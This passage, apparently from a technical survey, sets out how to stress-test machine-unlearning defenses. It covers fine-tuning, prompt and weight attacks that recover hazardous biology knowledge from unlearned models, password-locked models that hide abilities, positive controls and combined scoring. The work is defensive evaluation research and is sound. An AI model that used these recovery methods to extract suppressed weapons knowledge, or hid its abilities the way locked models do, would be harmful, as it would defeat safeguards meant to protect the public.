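| Seed of a fine-tuning attack | Every attack | The attacker | Count the best of several runs |

Some developers may want to keep a random value secret, which Carlini and colleagues accept if the defender can easily replace it and an attacker cannot extract it. RMU's vector would meet neither condition, because replacing it means repeating the unlearning, and someone with the weights can estimate the direction it leaves in the activations.

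When a defense's noise changes with every query, Carlini and colleagues advise fixing one draw and attacking that version. If the attack still fails, it is probably faulty. Once it works, the tester gradually restores the randomness and checks that the success rate begins to fall. Blaming the attack for a failure is reasonable with ECO, whose unchanged weights still contain the knowledge. It is less reasonable with a model that may have lost the knowledge, because even a good attack would fail if the knowledge were gone.

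### Attacking the mechanism and comparing models

*REBEL* (2026) evolves prompts against unlearned models. It argues that existing evaluations are often non-adaptive and can wrongly count a refusal under standard prompts as forgetting.

Carlini and colleagues also suggest removing the protective parts of a defense and attacking what is left. Many unlearning methods combine forgetting with training on the retain set, so a tester can put a second copy of the model through only the retain-set training. If an attack cannot get the hazardous answers even from that copy, something other than unlearning is making the attack fail.

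Repeated sampling is necessary because greedy decoding misses rare leaks, as the leak@$k$ results showed. The tester should also run every attack on the original model, which has no unlearning to undo. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, tested eleven attacks on versions of Llama 3 with eight billion weights. Their best prompt attack raised the original model's accuracy on the WMDP biology questions from 70% to 75%, probably by improving its test-taking.

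The tester should tune each attack afresh on a model that never saw the material, using as many steps, seeds and attempts as on the unlearned model. A string tuned on the unlearned model may fail on the other model only because it was not tuned for it, which would make the unlearned model seem to know more than it does.

Publishing an unlearning evaluation lets others find mistakes in it. Carlini and colleagues report that the researchers who broke the 2018 image defenses spent five times as long re-implementing them as attacking them. They also count only one paper that re-evaluates defenses for every ten that propose one. A developer who releases the exact model and code behind the published results saves critics most of the re-implementation work.

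### The five warning signs, translated

The signs that Athalye and colleagues compiled for image classifiers all have counterparts in unlearning:

| Image classifiers | Unlearned models |
|---|---|
| One-step attacks beat iterative ones | A short search or fine-tuning run recovers more than a long one |
| Black-box attacks beat white-box ones | Paraphrasing recovers more than a gradient search |
| Unlimited attacks do not always succeed | Full fine-tuning on the forget set does not restore the knowledge |
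| Random sampling finds adversarial examples | Random strings or plain resampling reveal answers that an optimized attack missed |
| Permitting larger changes does not help | Longer strings, more steps or more training texts do not recover more |

Short attacks can be effective. Che and colleagues raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of eight unlearning methods with a single fine-tuning step on 64 examples. A longer run may end with a lower score because it first recovers the knowledge and then damages the model. The tester should save copies of the model during the run and use the highest score among them. If a ten-step attack still beats every copy from a thousand-step attack, the longer attack has a fault, such as too high a learning rate.

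If paraphrasing recovers more than a gradient search, the search has probably stalled or has the wrong objective. Comparison with a prompt attack can also show when attacks on weights fall short. Che and colleagues tested a private prompt attack from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. On five of 65 unlearned models, it recovered more than the better of two fine-tuning attacks, so fine-tuning must have missed something on those models.

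Full fine-tuning on the forget set would teach the material even to a model that had never learned it, so the result is informative only if the attack fails, which means that the attack is faulty. Che and colleagues found that only one of nine fine-tuning attacks on TAR raised accuracy by more than 10 points, but these attacks used at most 16 steps and 128 examples, so they did not test an unlimited attack. Qi and colleagues had already recovered most of a TAR model's accuracy after changing the learning-rate schedule, which suggests that the short attacks were too weak.

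*The Unseen Threat* (2026) reports a case in which random noise revealed more than a stronger attack. The paper scores how well an unlearned classifier recognizes slightly altered forget-set images compared with a retrained one. A score above 1 means that the unlearned classifier has kept something from the original classifier. Most methods scored above 1 when the images were altered with random noise or a single gradient step, but several, including gradient ascent, scored close to 1 with ten steps of PGD. One possible reason is that PGD alters images to cause errors, so it may make both classifiers fail equally often and hide the difference between them.

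How to interpret the last sign depends on whether the attack gives the model new information. Training a model on more and more forget-set texts should raise its score whatever it knew before, so a flat curve points to a faulty attack. If the attack adds no information, a flat curve could also mean that the model has lost the knowledge. To tell a weak attack from missing knowledge, the tester needs a positive control, on which the curve should rise.

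### Planted weaknesses and locked abilities

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, made the positive control a routine test for image defenses. They repeat the following steps for each test image:

1. Make random altered versions of the image, some well within the permitted distance and some exactly at its limit.
2. Keep the network except for its last layer, and train a new last layer to separate the two groups without error.
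3. Run the developer's attack on this new classifier. Every version at the limit is now an adversarial example, so a good attack should find one.
4. Try about as many random changes as the attack had steps. If these succeed about as often, the test is too easy to be informative.

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the published evaluations of thirteen defenses, with a pass mark of 95%, and eleven evaluations failed. Stronger attacks had already broken nine of those eleven defenses. For one of the other two, the designers' attack found a planted example only 4% of the time, because their code let part of the network change during the attack. Zimmermann and colleagues corrected this and increased the number of steps from 20 to 75. The attack then found the planted example every time, and the defense's accuracy fell from 60% to at most 1%.

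An evaluation can pass the test and still be flawed, as two were. For one, the test was too easy, since random changes succeeded more than 75% of the time. For the other, the designers misused a working attack. They pushed each image away from the class the model predicted, even when that prediction was wrong, so the attack sometimes corrected a mistake. The test could not reveal this because the new classifier makes no mistakes on the original images.

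Defenses that detect and reject suspicious images need an additional test. The detector may never reject an image in the new task, so an attack that isn't designed to evade detectors could pass. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore also reverse the goal and require the attack to find images that the detector rejects.

Unlearning tests can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a tester plants invented birthdays in a model that RMU has treated for hazardous biology. Birthdays would not trigger RMU's disturbance, so even a useless attack would seem to recover them. The tester therefore has to check, before attacking, that the method stops the model from answering ordinary questions about the planted facts.

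In a password-locked model, the tester knows that an ability is present and that ordinary prompts do not bring it out. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models with about seven billion weights to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to bring out the better performance without the password.

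For tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden ability, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. Demonstrations in one field often unlocked other fields too, even those with different passwords. A fine-tuning attack that can't unlock these models is therefore a poor test of models whose abilities are harder to recover.

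Greenblatt and colleagues also tried rewarding correct answers instead of providing demonstrations. This worked less well in mathematics, where the locked model imitated a model so weak that there were few correct solutions to reward. An attack that learns from an unlearned model's leaks would have the same problem if the model produced only gibberish.

Password locks may be easier to undo than other ways of hiding knowledge. In a small experiment, unlocking models trained with the lock from the start took two to four times as many examples as unlocking models locked by later fine-tuning. Greenblatt and colleagues also consider their models poorly suited to testing prompt attacks, because they did not try to protect the models against jailbreaks.

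The best control hides knowledge in the same way as the method under test. ECO can serve as its own control, because a tester can switch off the noise and confirm that the model still has the knowledge. The same is true of any method that puts its changes into removable matrices. For new attacks on weights or activations, the RMU version of Zephyr can serve as a control, since Łucki and colleagues recovered nearly all of its biology accuracy. If an attack recovers nothing from that model, its failure against a similar method would be weak evidence that the method removed anything.

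The number of controls also limits how high a success rate the test can establish. If an attack succeeds on all of 20 independent controls, the 95% lower bound on its success rate is 86%. To show a rate of at least 95% with the same confidence, the attack would have to succeed on all of 59 controls. These bounds apply only to knowledge hidden in the same way as in the controls.

### Combining several attacks

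Suppose that one attack recovers the answers to questions 1 to 40 out of 100, and another recovers questions 31 to 70. Each scores 40%, and a report that gives only the best attack would also say 40%. But someone who uses both gets 70 answers. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend scoring image attacks example by example, and the rule also suits unlearning. If $s_{ia}$ is 1 when attack $a$ recovers answer $i$ and 0 otherwise, the combined score for $n$ questions is

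$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_a s_{ia},$$

which can never be lower than the score of the best single attack.

On multiple-choice questions, this rule also rewards guessing. If five attacks each make the model guess independently among four options, the chance that at least one guess is right is

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{3}{4}\right)^5 \approx 76\%.$$

With the eleven attacks that Che and colleagues used, it would be 96%. The same combined score for a model that never saw the material is therefore indispensable. Suppose the ignorant model scores $g$, and the unlearned model knows a share $\kappa$ of the answers, reveals all of those under attack and otherwise does as well as the ignorant one. Then

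$$S = \kappa + (1-\kappa)g, \qquad \kappa = \frac{S-g}{1-g}.$$

A combined score of 85% would mean the model retains about 37% of the answers if $g$ is 76%, but 80% of them if $g$ is 25%.

The tester could reduce successful guesses by shuffling the options three times and counting an answer as recovered only if the same attack gets it right every time. A pure guess then succeeds once in 64 tries, and at least one of five guessing attacks succeeds only 7.6% of the time. However, this rule also discards real but uncertain knowledge. Shuffling also does nothing against a model that always picks the longest option, so $g$ should be measured on a real model under the same attacks, not calculated from a formula for random guessing.

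For a claim about access, the combined score may overstate what a real user learns, because it counts a right answer even when the user can't tell which attack gave it. This matters less for a claim about knowledge, which is only about whether the model has the answer.

### Four earlier proposals

Several groups have proposed parts of such a standard. In *Towards Adversarial Evaluations for Inexact Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2022) plant a known effect in the training data. They swap the labels of some cat and dog pictures, train a classifier on all the data, and then have it unlearn the mislabeled pictures. If the classifier still confuses cats and dogs more than a model retrained without those pictures does, some of the swapped labels' influence remains. They measure the confusion on the swapped pictures to see what the model has memorized, and on new pictures to see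 whether the effect has spread.

When Goel and colleagues retrained only the last layer of a network, the more common test, which removes a whole class, indicated complete unlearning. Their test with swapped labels showed that the earlier layers still held much of the information that should have been removed. They also prove that two networks can be almost identical in weights and test error yet differ greatly in robustness and fairness, so similarity to a retrained model in weights and test error is not enough to show unlearning. Their test requires control over the original training, so it can evaluate an unlearning method but not a finished model. They do not say what score should count as a pass.

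Grimes and colleagues focus on privacy. They want researchers to report results for the worst-affected records instead of averages, and to include attackers who have the model's outputs from before and after unlearning. Such an attacker should learn no more than they could from the original model alone. None of the methods they tried failed this "do no harm" test. They also test repeated unlearning, since deletion requests arrive over time. When they removed 1% of CIFAR-10's training images at a time, one method soon reduced the classifier to guessing, while others maintained or improved its accuracy.

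Xuan and Li (2025), in *RUB*, offer a benchmark that covers 15 methods for image classifiers and generators. Their Unlearning Mapping Attack looks for an input that makes the unlearned model $f_u$ respond as the original model $f$ responded to a forgotten example $x$. For classifiers it solves

$$\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} D\big(f_u(x+\delta),\, f(x)\big),$$

where $D$ measures the difference between the two outputs. After one method had pruned and fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 classifier, the classifier recognized none of the forgotten class's ordinary images. With changes of at most 8 of 255 brightness levels per pixel, it recognized 98.3% of them. The search uses PGD, so a method with obfuscated gradients could defeat it without removing anything.

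Che and colleagues come closest to a general test for language models. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama 3, saved each model at eight stages, and added one published model, for a total of 65 models. Five of their attacks change the prompt, and six change activations or weights. They tuned each attack to work on all questions at once so that it could not just force one particular answer. The table shows the biology accuracy of the best version of each of five methods.

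| Method | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best attack on activations or weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Circuit breaking | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| GradDiff | 25% | 27% | 67% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Circuit breaking would have looked nearly perfect to a tester who used only prompts. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much as the best of the five prompt attacks. Che and colleagues therefore propose using fine-tuning to estimate conservatively what undiscovered prompts might recover.

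This estimate is useful but not a guaranteed upper limit. It held for 60 of the 65 models against the private attack from the UK AI Security Institute, but many of the models were stages of the same training run, so the tests were not independent. *REBEL* also reports that tests based on relearning can substantially underestimate what evolved prompts recover. The estimate can also be too high, because some of the fine-tuning used biology papers and may have taught the model new information.

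Each proposal supplies something that the others lack:

| Proposal | Knowledge planted on purpose | Retrained model for comparison | Attacks on weights or activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goel and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No |
| Grimes and colleagues | No | Yes | No |
| Xuan and Li | No | For classifiers only | No |
| Che and colleagues | No | No | Yes |

All four use procedures that change little from one unlearning method to the next, so none of them replaces an attack designed for the particular method.

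### The cost of testing

Strong tests of influence can take a huge amount of compute. Grimes and colleagues describe a membership inference attack that needs 10,000 unlearning runs on each of 256 models, or more than 2.5 million runs for one method. When that isn't feasible, they recommend a weaker version that needs only one run. A compromise is also possible, since Hayes and colleagues needed only about 10,000 runs per method.

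Recovery attacks take much less work. The fine-tuning attacks by Che and colleagues took at most 16 steps, and their attacks on weights and activations needed less computation than the leading prompt searches. Many attacks also succeeded or failed together. Three underlying factors explained 89% of the variation across their eleven attacks, so a few attacks of different types may be almost as informative as the full set. *TamperBench* (2026) reduces the work further by collecting attacks, defenses and standard measurements in one toolkit, although somebody still has to write the adaptive attack.

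Testers can also stop early if a model answers plain questions about the forget set, since an elaborate attack would then add little. Gupta and colleagues did not attack prompt-based unlearning methods because those had already failed the ordinary test of forgetting when the forget set grew.

Retraining a large model for comparison takes more compute than any other step, and a test with invented facts can partly replace it. A developer could write 400 random birthdays, teach the model 200 of them, and then apply the unlearning method to those 200. The developer should choose the 200 at random so that neither group is easier to guess. Running the same attack on the 200 birthdays the model never learned shows how many an attacker can recover through guessing and practice with the format. This test takes fairly little compute, but knowledge from the original training may be harder to remove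 than facts from a short round of fine-tuning, so a claim about hazardous biology would still need evidence from models that never saw that material.

### Attacks too dangerous to publish

Publishing a string that unlocks weapons knowledge in a widely used model could help people misuse that knowledge. The experiment with the UK AI Security Institute suggests one way to handle this. Only the Institute's co-authors knew how the private attack worked, but the paper reports how well it did on all 65 models. Keeping an attack secret also prevents developers from training their models specifically against it.

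Secrecy makes mistakes harder to find, though. Published code exposed the error in the attack on SAP, for example. A developer could publish the full attack code with a version of the model that has unlearned harmless invented facts. For the hazardous version, the developer could publish the attack's objective, settings and success rate, and let an independent institute run it. Readers could then check the attack code without seeing the dangerous strings.

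How much to withhold depends on what is already public. Che and colleagues released 64 of their treated models, all made from an open version of Llama 3. Since anyone could already download that version with its biology knowledge intact, the release probably added little risk. A company that keeps its original model private would take a greater risk by releasing the weights of an unlearned copy, because people could recover from them what the company meant to remove.

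### Whether any method can pass

Xuan and Li's results contradict the objection that no model could withstand such attacks. Their attack never made a retrained classifier recognize a forgotten class on any of three image datasets, even when it changed each pixel by up to 16 brightness levels. On the hardest dataset, a classifier treated with SalUn, a leading unlearning method, had 6% accuracy on the forgotten classes before the attack and nearly 100% after it.

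The comparison may make retraining look somewhat better than it is. If the retrained classifier kept an output for the forgotten class, its training would have taught it never to choose that output, which would make the class unusually hard to bring back. Xuan and Li also have no retrained baseline for image generators, where a model might rebuild a forgotten picture from related material. Still, the result shows that a model can withstand an attack that defeats most unlearning methods.

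Many claims could not meet a standard that demanded zero recovery. No method that Che and colleagues tested kept accuracy below 36% under the best attack. But the models that O'Brien and colleagues trained without hazardous biology documents scored about 40% on the same questions, so a score of 36% doesn't necessarily mean that any hazardous knowledge remained. The 36% score came from TAR, which often had trouble producing fluent text, so a pass should also require that the model is still useful.

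Developers should report the difference between the unlearned model's score and the ignorant model's score, with its uncertainty. Suppose that under the same attacks, an unlearned model answers 41% of 1,000 questions correctly and an ignorant model answers 40%. If we treat the two results as independent, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −3 to +5 points. The developer can then state that these attacks recover at most about five points more from the unlearned model than from a model that never saw the material, but cannot claim that the test has shown the difference to be zero.
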